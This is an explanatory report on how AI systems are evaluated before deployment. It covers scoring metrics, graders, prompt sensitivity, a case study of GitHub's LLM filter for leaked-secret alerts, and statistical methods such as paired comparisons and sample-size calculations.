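# Pre-deployment evaluation of AI systems: measuring accuracy and hallucination, comparing prompts and models, and what the tests miss

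## What a pre-deployment evaluation consists of

A pre-deployment evaluation, which engineers usually call an "eval", is a repeatable test that developers run on an AI system before they release it or change it. They give the system a chosen set of inputs, grade the outputs, and turn the grades into a score that they can compare with another version's. Most such systems are now built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM can give different outputs to the same input on different runs, and a single question may have dozens of acceptable answers. Methods for testing ordinary software, where each input has one correct output, therefore only partly apply.

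Early LLM evaluations mostly checked a single response to a single prompt. Tests in which a model uses tools over many steps became common later, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Official guidance is more recent. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft, AI 800-2, for comment. NIST wrote in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a practical manual the same month, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In July NAAIMES, a network of ten governmental members including the United States, Britain and the European Union, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NIST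 released another draft in August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for organisations that want to design their own assessments. Terms still vary between documents, so a "test item" in one is a "task" in another, and a "grader" may be called an "evaluator".

### One question, four parts

For example, an electronics shop might be about to release an assistant that answers customers' questions. Someone asks, "Can I send my wireless headphones back, and who pays the postage?" The shop's policy, similar to one IMDA uses as an illustration, allows a refund within 14 days and requires the customer to pay the return postage.

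The question becomes a test item once the shop's staff have written down what a good reply must contain, which here is the 14 days and the fact that the customer pays. Anthropic suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on any reply, and that the item should make clear everything the grader will check. If the staff expected the reply to mention how long the refund takes but didn't say so in the item, a good answer that left this out would fail.

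The system under test is everything that shapes the reply. It includes the model, the prompt (the standing instructions that the developers place before every conversation) and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. It also includes the software that searches the policy pages and adds the relevant passage to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The harness is the software that feeds the model inputs, runs its tools and collects its outputs. If any of these changes, the old score may no longer hold. NAAIMES warns that two hosting companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so the choice of host also matters.

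Suppose the assistant replies that the customer has 14 days and that the shop covers the postage. A grader, either a person or a program, compares this with the reference answer and finds that the first claim is right and the second is wrong. The item fails under an all-or-nothing rule but earns half a mark with partial credit. All-or-nothing seems better here, because a customer who relies on the reply will face an unexpected bill.

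The last part of an evaluation is the rule that turns many grades into one score. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all test items answered correctly, so 170 passes out of 200 give 85%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two meanings of that figure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these 200 items, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy carries more uncertainty because the 200 items are only a sample of that population. The shop wants the generalised figure, since its customers will not type the same 200 questions.

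Each attempt at an item is called a trial. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of trials will get the same item right three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. The 98% may be good enough for a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts. A shop whose customers each get one reply should look at the success rate per trial, and also at the 42% if it wants everyone who asks about headphones to get the same answer. Repeated trials also show whether failures are consistent, since two systems can have equal accuracy while one always fails on the same items and the other fails on different items each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues on this ground that a single run should never count as proof of reliability; the researchers ran each task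 five times. Developers can fix a consistent set of failures or route those questions elsewhere, but they can't do this when the failures change from run to run.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy can overstate how well a system works when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant must also forward any message that reports a dangerous product, such as an overheating battery, to a member of staff. The developers test it on 200 messages, 20 of which report a danger, and count how many of each kind it forwards.

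| | Message reports a danger | Message does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant passes it to staff | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Assistant handles it alone | 4 | 172 | 176 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The assistant made the right decision on 188 of the 200 messages (16 + 172), so its accuracy is 94%. Precision is the share of its alarms that were justified, here 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real dangers that it caught, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The eight needless alarms are false positives, and the four missed dangers are false negatives. An assistant that never raised an alarm would still have an accuracy of 90% on this set, but its recall would be zero.

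Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. If the developers make the assistant raise alerts more readily, it will catch more of the dangers but also send staff more trivia. Deciding which error is worse is a business question, not a statistical one. IMDA gives the example of hiring, where one employer wants to miss no deserving candidate (high recall) and another wants no unqualified candidates on the shortlist (high precision).

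Evaluators can also measure precision and recall within a single long answer by first splitting it into separate claims. Suppose a full account of the headphone policy contains five claims, and the assistant's reply makes four, three of them correct. The reply's precision is 75% (three of four), and its recall, often called completeness in this use, is 60% (three of five). IMDA suggests that a question-answering service may reasonably put precision first, because a customer can follow up about what the reply left out.

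### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is either false or not supported by the given source. A reply can have either fault without the other. If the shop shortened its return period from 21 days to 14 but nobody updated the policy page, an assistant that reads the page and promises 21 days is making a false statement that its source supports. If it adds that the headphones charge by USB-C, which is true but appears on none of its source pages, that statement is correct but unsupported. Engineers call a reply "grounded" when the source supports every claim in it.

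The faults a test can detect depend on what the grader compares the output with. A grader that has a verified answer to each question can check whether the output is true. If it has only the source document, it can check whether the output is grounded in that document, but not whether the document is out of date. In tests of summaries, a word-for-word copy of the source would be perfectly grounded and complete, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

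Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and it is often the right response. The shop's assistant should decline a question about criminal law, and it should also decline a question about headphones if the policy pages don't cover it. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency that tests abstention by building questions from a knowledge base, removing the relevant information piece by piece, and checking whether the model answers anyway. A fair test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get full marks. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it built tests for web search, and it included both queries that called for a search and queries that the model should answer from what it already knew.

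Abstention also makes scores harder to compare. Suppose version A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 20, while version B answers 75 correctly and gets 25 wrong. Version B has higher accuracy but gives customers two and a half times as many false answers. Version A's hallucination rate is 10% of all questions but 12.5% of the questions it attempted, so a published rate means little without its denominator.

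### Programs, people and LLM judges as graders

The simplest grader is a fixed rule in a program. Exact match, which checks whether the output is identical to the reference answer, suits multiple-choice questions and standard refusal messages. For code, a program can run the software that the model wrote and check whether it passes its tests. These rules are fast and give the same verdict every time, but exact match rejects correct paraphrases, such as "couch" when the reference is "sofa". Fixed rules can also produce very inaccurate scores. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that the model scored 95% after the faults were repaired and it was run in a less restrictive harness.

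A program can also check the assistant's actions as well as its text. An assistant may say it has issued a refund when it hasn't, and the program can detect this by querying the shop's database. Anthropic outlines such a test for a support agent, in which the grader checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through, and that it did not exceed $100.

Human raters remain the standard for anything that takes judgement, such as tone or whether a summary has left out the most important point. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so teams tend to use them late and on small samples. IMDA reports that when it and the Singapore Academy of Law tested a tool that summarises court judgments, they first measured how far the wording overlapped with reference summaries, then checked the meaning sentence by sentence with an automated method, and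 only then brought in human raters to catch subtler errors.

An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader. It receives a reply and a rubric (a written list of criteria), often with the question and a reference answer, and returns a verdict. Judges are useful when there are more free-form answers than a human team could read, but they make errors, such as favoring longer replies. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample before relying on it. Anthropic recommends grading with programs where possible, using judges for the rest, and using people sparingly to check the judges. It also advises letting a judge return "Unknown" so that it doesn't make up a verdict when it lacks the information.

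### Which items, and who has seen them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. Public benchmarks save work and allow comparison with other people's results, but they are a poor test of how a system handles a specialized subject such as headphones. IMDA strongly encourages teams to write private test sets around their own users and documents, with at least 30 to 50 items for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Anthropic suggests starting with as few as 20 to 50 items drawn from real failures, arguing that early changes to a system have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. Once the system is good and the improvements become small, detecting them takes a larger sample.

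Private items also help with diagnosis. Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers who see a composite benchmark score move by a few points and cannot tell why. A change is easier to explain when the test covers one specific behaviour, such as whether the assistant states who pays the postage. Secrecy matters too, because a model may have been trained on a public item. In 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

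Even a private test set becomes less reliable if the team keeps looking at it. If developers try thirty wordings of a prompt on the same 100 items and keep the best one, they have partly selected for a wording that happens to suit those items, and its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. To avoid this, the team splits the items into a development set, which it uses for tuning, and a held-out set, which it leaves alone until tuning is finished. NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning prompts and settings. As a starting point, it proposes two to five items for free experiment, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final measurement, with no overlap. It adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. In a set of 100 items, for example, a 20% share leaves only 20 for the final measurement.

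### From stored questions to live customers

Everything up to this point is offline evaluation, which means testing on stored inputs without live users. It is the only stage at which a failure does no harm, and a team can repeat it after every change. It can show whether the new version does better or worse than the old one on the cases the team thought to include. To catch regressions, where a change makes the system worse at something it did before, developers often keep a separate set of items that the system already handles. Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100% on these items, so any drop is a warning. IMDA wants the pass mark fixed before the test, so that nobody moves it after seeing the result, and it wants people to read the failures even when the system passes. A system that scores 99% may still give dangerous answers in the other 1%, such as advice to keep using a swollen battery.

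The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives a copy of live customers' messages and writes replies that no customer sees, while the old version continues to serve everyone. The team learns whether the new version copes with the real mix of inputs, including misspelt and bizarre ones, and where its replies differ from the old version's. Bizzi's *ADLC Stage 3, Testing (Shadow + A/B)* says that the company's test suite missed most of the regressions that reached this point, and that shadow running or a 1% release caught them. This is one firm's account of its own practice, but the mechanism is plausible because live traffic contains cases that nobody thought to include in the tests. Shadow running can't show how people react to the new replies. Customers are responding to the old version, so a long conversation soon diverges from the one they would have had with the new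 version.

Online evaluation measures a system on live users. Many teams begin with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* puts the usual share at 1% or less and limits the aim to finding obvious harm, such as crashes and bursts of errors. A sample that small will not show subtle gains. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares an outcome it chose in advance, such as the share of customers who had to write again. FeatBit's *Should You Run a Shadow Test Before an A/B Test?* explains that a canary release shows whether it is safe to continue, while an A/B test shows whether the change improves the chosen measure without harming others. Anthropic notes that A/B tests can take days or weeks to give a clear result, and that they give the team less information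 about why the measure changed.

If the result holds up, the team gradually gives more users the new version and stays ready to roll it back. Google's *Canarying Releases* makes comparing the new and old versions part of the release process, so that a bad result can stop the rollout. A gradual rollout shows whether the system still works properly with ten or fifty times as many users.

Monitoring then continues for as long as the system is in real use (production). Live questions arrive without reference answers, so teams sample conversations and rely more on LLM judges, according to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025). By the time they find a new kind of failure, it has already affected a customer. They add examples of it to the offline set, and the next version has to pass those too.

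## GitHub's secret scanner: choosing a prompt and a model on a private test set

Programmers sometimes leave a password or an access key in the code they upload to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share software, and anyone who can read the code can then use that credential. GitHub's secret scanning looks for these leaks and raises alerts, but many strings only look like secrets, such as sample values in documentation or random identifiers. False alarms waste developers' time, and developers who see too many may stop trusting the alerts. GitHub and Microsoft therefore use an LLM to filter the detector's results before they reach developers. The LLM classifies each suspicious string as a real credential or a false alarm, based on the string and some of the code around it. In *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, Microsoft scientists Wakabayashi and Chen (2026)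 describe how the team tested this filter.

### Deciding what counts as better

The team first asked whether the filter could remove false alarms and still catch enough real secrets to be safe. It aimed to raise precision by reducing false alarms, and it treated recall (here, the share of real secrets that still produce an alert) as a safety limit. The team decided in advance how far recall could fall and rejected any version whose recall fell further. Versions also had to meet practical limits on latency (response time), cost, reliability and compatibility with the existing software. Among the versions that met every limit, the team picked the one that removed the most false alarms.

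A suppressed alert about a working key can let an intruder in, which is far more harmful than the few minutes wasted on a needless alert. A single blended score would have been simpler, but a big gain in precision could have raised it even if the scanner missed more secrets.

An earlier result shows why measuring recall requires test items that contain real secrets. In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reported that the filter had removed 75.76% of a set of false alarms, against a target of 65%. Customers had confirmed that every alert in the set was false, so the test could not measure how many real secrets the filter would wrongly remove. GitHub adds that the system kept "strong detection performance", but gives no recall figure.

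### Reading the run log

The team reran its offline test after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the input or the surrounding software. For each run, it recorded the versions of all of these and of the test set, and it changed only one major variable at a time. Wakabayashi and Chen illustrate the method with a short log of hypothetical figures. The last two columns below follow from their precision and recall figures, assuming the test set contains 1,000 real secrets.

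| Run | Prompt | Model | Precision | Recall | Latency | False alarms | Missed secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-001 (baseline) | v1 | A | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.2 s | 319 | 220 |
| R-002 | v2 | A | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.2 s | 257 | 230 |
| R-003 | v1 | B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.0 s | 281 | 200 |

In the baseline run, a recall of 0.78 means that 780 of the 1,000 secrets produce an alert. Those 780 make up 71% of all alerts, so there are about 1,099 alerts, of which 319 are false.

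R-002 differs from the baseline only in its prompt, and R-003 differs only in its model, so the team knows where to look for the cause of any difference in results. If the team had changed both at once and precision had risen, it might have paid for a new model when the new prompt alone had caused the improvement. An improvement from one change might also have hidden harm from the other.

The choice between the two depends on the recall limit. If the team accepts a drop of one point, R-002 wins under its rule because it removes 62 false alarms and R-003 removes only 38. If the team accepts no drop, R-003 wins. A sensible team might prefer R-003 even under the looser limit, because R-002 raises 24 fewer false alarms but misses 30 more secrets and is slower. A team that dislikes that tradeoff has set its limit too loosely, and it can find this out by trying the rule on made-up figures before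 the real test. Gaps of three or four points may also be due to chance if the test set is small, as the next section discusses.

An obvious next run would combine prompt v2 with Model B. Adding the two gains gives a predicted precision of 0.78, but that assumes the new wording helps Model B as much as it helped Model A. The log has results for both models only on v1, the baseline prompt. If v2 works well with Model A but poorly with Model B, the models' ranking could reverse.

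### Making the test as messy as real code

GitHub had already learned that tidy test cases can miss serious failures. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes an earlier password detector, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, that did reasonably well on hand-picked cases. When GitHub gave it to the first customers, it would "fail spectacularly in some customer repositories" (a repository is a project's store of files). The model couldn't interpret file types and layouts unlike the conventional code that LLMs mostly train on.

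GitHub added those customers' reports to its test set and used GPT-4 to write more cases based on alerts in open-source projects. The broader set was good enough to compare techniques. Asking the model the same question many times and taking a vote made its answers more consistent but did not materially change precision. Having GPT-4 check GPT-3.5-Turbo's findings raised precision without lowering recall, but cost more. Before the general release in October 2024, GitHub also rescanned repositories from its public trial with the improved detector and compared the new alerts with the old ones. In some cases false positives fell by 94%, with very few additional real passwords missed.

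The later filter had a similar problem with distracting code. Wakabayashi and Chen give the example of a file that holds a sample value named "example_token" and, two lines below it, the string the model must assess, named "candidate_value". The model may assess the sample value instead, because its name sounds more like a secret, and give a plausible explanation about the wrong string. A test item with only one suspicious string can't reveal this fault, so the team kept the surrounding code in its test items and presented it in the same format and with the same constraints as in production.

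GitHub's software gives the model only the lines that show how the code uses the string, because GitHub found that whole files added noise, cost and delay. If the code later passes the string to a database client, for instance, the string is more likely to be a real password. A fair test has to give the model what the production software would give it, even when that leaves out something relevant. For cases too rare to collect, such as unusual formatting or indirect references, the team supplemented realistic data with artificial examples based on failures it had seen.

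### Why a closed alert is not a correct answer

Old alerts could be an easy source of test items because customers have already dealt with them, but a closed alert was not necessarily a false alarm. The programming reference for GitHub's *secret scanning* lists six ways to resolve an alert, only one of which is "false_positive". Another is "revoked", which, according to Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Security Alerts*, means that the owner has replaced the credential and the old one no longer works, so the scanner was right to flag it. Developers also close alerts because they accept the risk or need to unblock their work, and sometimes they pick the wrong reason.

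Suppose a team labels 100 closed alerts as false alarms, but 30 of them concerned real keys that the owners had since replaced. Measured against these labels, a filter that hides all 100 alerts makes no errors, while one that correctly shows those 30 makes 30 errors. If the team tunes its prompt on these labels, it will move towards the more dangerous filter, which hides alerts about real keys.

Closed alerts can include very different kinds of strings, as GitHub's own backlog shows. When GitHub scanned its more than 15,000 internal repositories, it found over 20,000 alerts, about 18,000 of them in five repositories. Those 18,000 were a mixture of test data, deactivated credentials and realistic fakes, and staff closed them in bulk within days. That was reasonable because none of the strings still worked, but using the closed alerts as test labels would lump together fakes and credentials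 that had once been real. Before labeling anything, the team needs to decide whether a deactivated key counts as a secret, which depends on what it wants the filter to do.

Checking every label by hand takes too long for a large set, so Wakabayashi and Chen use an LLM judge to decide which items people should review. Software handles the clear, low-risk cases. People review an item when the judge's confidence is low, when its verdict differs from the filter's or the existing label, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also periodically check a sample of the confident cases, because the judge and the filter can both be wrong for the same reason. Their corrections go back into the test set. Because the judge's verdict is itself a prediction, its prompt needs version numbers and tests like any other part of the system.

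### Sorting errors by cause

A precision of 0.75 means that three in four alerts are right, but a team can't tell from it what to fix. The team read samples of the filter's false positives and false negatives and traced each to its likely source: the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. When the model had assessed the wrong string, the prompt or the layout of the input needed to change. When it had lacked a decisive line of code, the software that gathers the context needed work. When the label was wrong, the team corrected the data. Rewriting the prompt to fit a wrong label would have made the filter worse. Reading dozens or hundreds of failures this way is slow, but each recurring pattern suggests a specific change that the team can test in the next run.

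After repeated rounds of this, the filter produced 95% fewer false positives on the offline test set, and recall stayed within the limit. Wakabayashi and Chen write that offline evaluation "did not prove how the system would behave in every production scenario" but gave enough evidence to justify an online experiment. The post omits the size of the test set, the figures for recall and its limit, and any results from live use, so outsiders can conclude less than the team could. The rise from 76% in June to 95% in August is also not a reliable measure of progress, because GitHub does not say that the two figures come from the same items.

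On October 7, 2026, GitHub moved customers who receive AI-detected password alerts to a different model, according to GitHub's *Purpose-built model for leaked secret detection* (2026). The new model is a version of ModernBERT, a small language model that scores text instead of writing it, and GitHub trained it specifically to recognise credentials. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub adopts cheaper AI model to catch secrets developers leave in code* that the new model costs over 98% less to run than the previous LLM pipeline. The median scan took 86% less time. That speed let GitHub also check code as a developer uploads it, before the secret has leaked. Ozturkler and Fu (2026) also report in *GitHub's model for secret detection* an 11.5% rise in what they call weighted acceptance, so the savings apparently did not reduce quality.

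The developers of the new model grouped examples that shared a repository or a suspicious string before dividing the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a near-copy of a training example could have ended up in the test set and inflated the score.

### How far wording and format move the scores

The hypothetical log did not show whether Model B would still beat Model A on a different prompt. In an early study of this question, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They varied the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering style, but kept the instructions and worked examples the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they tested ten randomly chosen plausible formats and measured the accuracy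 gap between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

These changes also reversed some comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2 13B or LLaMA-2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. A team could therefore have found apparently solid evidence for picking either model, depending on formatting details such as a colon or a line break.

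Those models are now very old, but larger and better-trained ones still have the problem. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded. The researchers altered questions from standard benchmarks without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos, splitting words, padding the prompt with quotation marks or paraphrasing it. They measured how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each type. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, damage to individual words lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Paraphrasing lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but 5.7 for GPT-5. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be smaller at higher settings. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its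 accuracy rose, but its average loss from damaged words fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

If every model loses five points, the best model is still the best, so a fall in scores need not affect the choice. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) therefore measures changes in score and changes in ranking separately. For scores, it uses the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across prompts. For rankings, it uses the average rank correlation between pairs of prompts. The correlation is 1 when two prompts put the models in the same order and −1 when they put them in opposite orders.

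In *Brittlebench*, a single alteration changed the order of the six open models (those anyone can download) in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the instability, because it counts a swap between two nearly equal models as a change. The rank correlations are more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, they were between 0.87 and 0.91 when the researchers split words or put spaces around punctuation, so the order stayed mostly the same. They were only 0.63 to 0.67 when the researchers put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Each condition was run once, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

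### A study in which the prompt changed the winner

Manik and Wang tested bigger differences between prompts in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026). They gave seven open models the same 238 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering school science, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model answered under three prompt styles: a direct question, an instruction to reason step by step, and that instruction with worked examples. Manik and Wang then combined the results into a score weighted 70% toward mathematics. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models led under all three styles, but not in the same order.

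| Prompt style | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.776 | 0.751 |
| Step by step | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| Step by step with examples | 0.699 | 0.758 |

A team that tested only direct questions would choose the larger model, which needs 48 GB of graphics memory. With either of the other prompts, it would choose the smaller one, which needs 15 GB. The rankings otherwise changed little, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between prompt styles. In this test, wording rarely turned a weak model into a strong one, but it did change the order of close competitors, and those are usually what a team has to choose between. The two models' best configurations scored 0.776 and 0.758, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

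Some of the apparent sensitivity came from the grading. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because it wrote long chains of reasoning and usually gave no final answer that the grading program could extract. When Manik and Wang searched the full replies for likely answers, they found correct ones in 45% to 51% of them. In a separate test on science questions, four models averaged 58% accuracy when they had to reply with the answer alone, and 89% when the prompt allowed a few short steps of reasoning followed by the answer on a marked line. The low scores were still good reason for caution for anyone planning to use these models with that prompt and that software, but they were a poor measure of what the models could work out.

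The same study shows why a surprisingly good score needs an error analysis too. Phi-4-Reasoning got 100% on the questions about misconceptions when the prompt included worked examples. Manik and Wang then found that the correct answer was always option A in their prepared copy of the test. After they shuffled the options and corrected the prompt, the model scored 0.6%.

When an LLM judge grades the outputs, its prompt matters too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions changed the models' rank positions in 43.3% of comparisons on a test of factual correctness but in none on a test of conversation quality, even though correctness seems less subjective. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt halfway through a comparison should therefore regrade the earlier outputs.

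### The same prompt for every model, or each model's best?

Manik and Wang gave every model the same prompts so that differences in prompt-writing would not affect the comparison. This suits a team that wants to know what will happen if it changes only the model, as in run R-003. But Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another, so any shared prompt will favour some models. In a company, it will probably favour the model already in use, because the team wrote the prompt while looking at that model's mistakes.

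Testing each model with its own best prompt is closer to what users will get, since a team releases a model and a prompt together. But it is difficult to put equal effort into tuning the prompt for every model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this problem on a leaderboard of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search by meaning. Giving one model at a time its best-scoring prompt, while leaving the others on their defaults, was enough to change the rankings meaningfully. A developer who tries many prompts on their own model and reports the best result gains the same advantage over rivals who tried only one, even without intending to cheat.

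For a decision like GitHub's, it makes sense to do both in turn. The team first swaps the model but keeps the existing prompt, which isolates the effect of the model. It then allows each model the same number of prompt attempts on the development set and compares each model's best prompt on held-out items. At least one attempt should be short and plain, because Wakabayashi and Chen observe that a stronger model may do better with a simple prompt than an older model does with a heavily tuned one. In their hypothetical log, the team would run v2 on Model B and then write a new prompt for Model B from scratch.

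None of this works when users write the prompts themselves, as they do with a general chatbot. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats, and they covered 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for under $10 per task on average. A model that scores between 70% and 80% depending on the wording may then be a worse choice than one that stays between 74% and 77%.

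## Two prompts and 500 questions: telling a real difference from noise

A gap of a few points between two prompts, like those in GitHub's illustrative run log, can come from a real difference between the prompts or from chance in which questions the team tested. Suppose a team runs two prompts once each on the same 500 questions. Prompt A produces 400 correct answers (80%) and prompt B produces 415 (83%). The table compares their answers.

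| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 387 | 13 | 400 |
| A wrong | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

B correctly answers 28 questions that A got wrong and misses 13 that A got right, a net gain of 15 out of 500 questions, or 3 percentage points. The team wants to know whether B would also do better on the questions customers ask next month.

### How far off a single score can be

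The usual method comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Another sample of 500 would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to the next.

To calculate it, the team counts each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. If the prompt's true accuracy is p, a right answer differs from p by 1 − p, and a wrong one differs by p. The average squared difference, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

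SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 points, for prompt A and 1.68 points for prompt B. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval for A is therefore 80% ± 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%, and the interval for B is 79.7% to 86.3%. If the team repeated the test with many fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

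Since n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula accounts only for random variation in which questions were sampled. If the answer key has errors or the questions are easier than the ones customers ask, the score will be wrong in a way the interval doesn't reflect.

### Comparing the prompts question by question

If A and B had each answered a separate set of 500 questions, the variances of their scores would add, so the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.68²), or 2.45 points. The 95% interval for B's gain would run from −1.8 to 7.8 points. B could be almost two points worse than A, so the team could not be confident that B was an improvement.

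But A and B answered the same questions, so a sample with unusually many hard questions would lower both scores and barely change the difference between them. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting A's result from B's on each question. The difference is +1 on 28 questions, −1 on 13 and 0 on the other 459, so its average is 0.03, or 3 points. The average of its square is 41/500, or 0.082, and subtracting 0.03² leaves a variance of 0.0811. The standard error is √(0.0811/500), or 1.27 points, which gives an interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points. This interval excludes zero, even though the team tested no additional questions.

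In general, the variance of a difference equals the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance, which here measures how much the two prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. Both prompts are right on 77.4% of questions, compared with the 66.4% (0.80 × 0.83) expected if their successes were unrelated. The covariance is the gap between these, 0.11, so the variance of the difference is again 0.16 + 0.1411 − 0.22 = 0.0811. Pairing helps more when the systems tend to get the same questions right, and Miller expects some overlap even between unrelated models. He asks developers to publish paired differences and correlations because outsiders can't calculate them from two overall scores.

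The paired comparison favours B, even though the separate intervals for A and B overlap by nearly four points. Many readers check for this overlap instead of making the paired comparison.

McNemar's test reaches a similar result from the 41 disagreements alone. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, items on which both systems agree carry no information about a difference between them. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The test statistic is (|28 − 13| − 1)²/(28 + 13) = 4.78, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

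The chance that B is better also depends on how plausible an improvement was beforehand, so this result doesn't mean that chance is 97%. The true gain could be as small as half a point, which may not justify releasing B if it is slower or more expensive. The team should also read the 13 answers that became wrong under B, because a few dangerous errors could outweigh the 28 corrections.

### How many questions the test needs

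A test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the chance that it gives a significant result when a difference of a certain size really exists, and evaluators often aim for 80%. For one run of each prompt, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

Here V is the variance of the question-by-question difference, and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The observed gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The true gain has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of samples to reach it.

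With V at 0.081, detecting a gain of 3 points takes about 700 questions. Detecting 1 point at the same rate of disagreement takes about 6,400, since an effect a third as large needs nine times as many questions. The team's 500 questions had only about a 65% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain, so the team was a little lucky. Detecting the same gain with separate questions for each prompt would have taken about 2,600 questions per prompt.

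The number of questions needed depends heavily on the rate of disagreement, which the team can estimate from earlier runs. Miller's example assumes a higher variance and needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, so he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The smaller sets that Anthropic and IMDA suggest are only for finding larger effects. With 200 questions and the disagreement rate in this section's example, a team can reliably detect a change of about 5.7 points. Smaller losses have reached users, including the 3% drop in Claude Code described later in this report.

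Miller also shows how the number of questions can change a decision. He compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, on three real benchmarks. Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on a coding test and a multilingual arithmetic test, while Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test. Someone who counted wins would choose Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, whereas the coding test has only 164 and the arithmetic test repeats the same 250 problems in ten languages.

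### Related questions and small test sets

A common mistake is to apply the standard formula, which assumes that questions are independent, to questions that are related. In the arithmetic test, a model that misunderstands a problem in English will probably also get it wrong in French. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation between scores within a group of related questions. If the model always gets a group all right or all wrong, each group counts as one observation. If scores within a group are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

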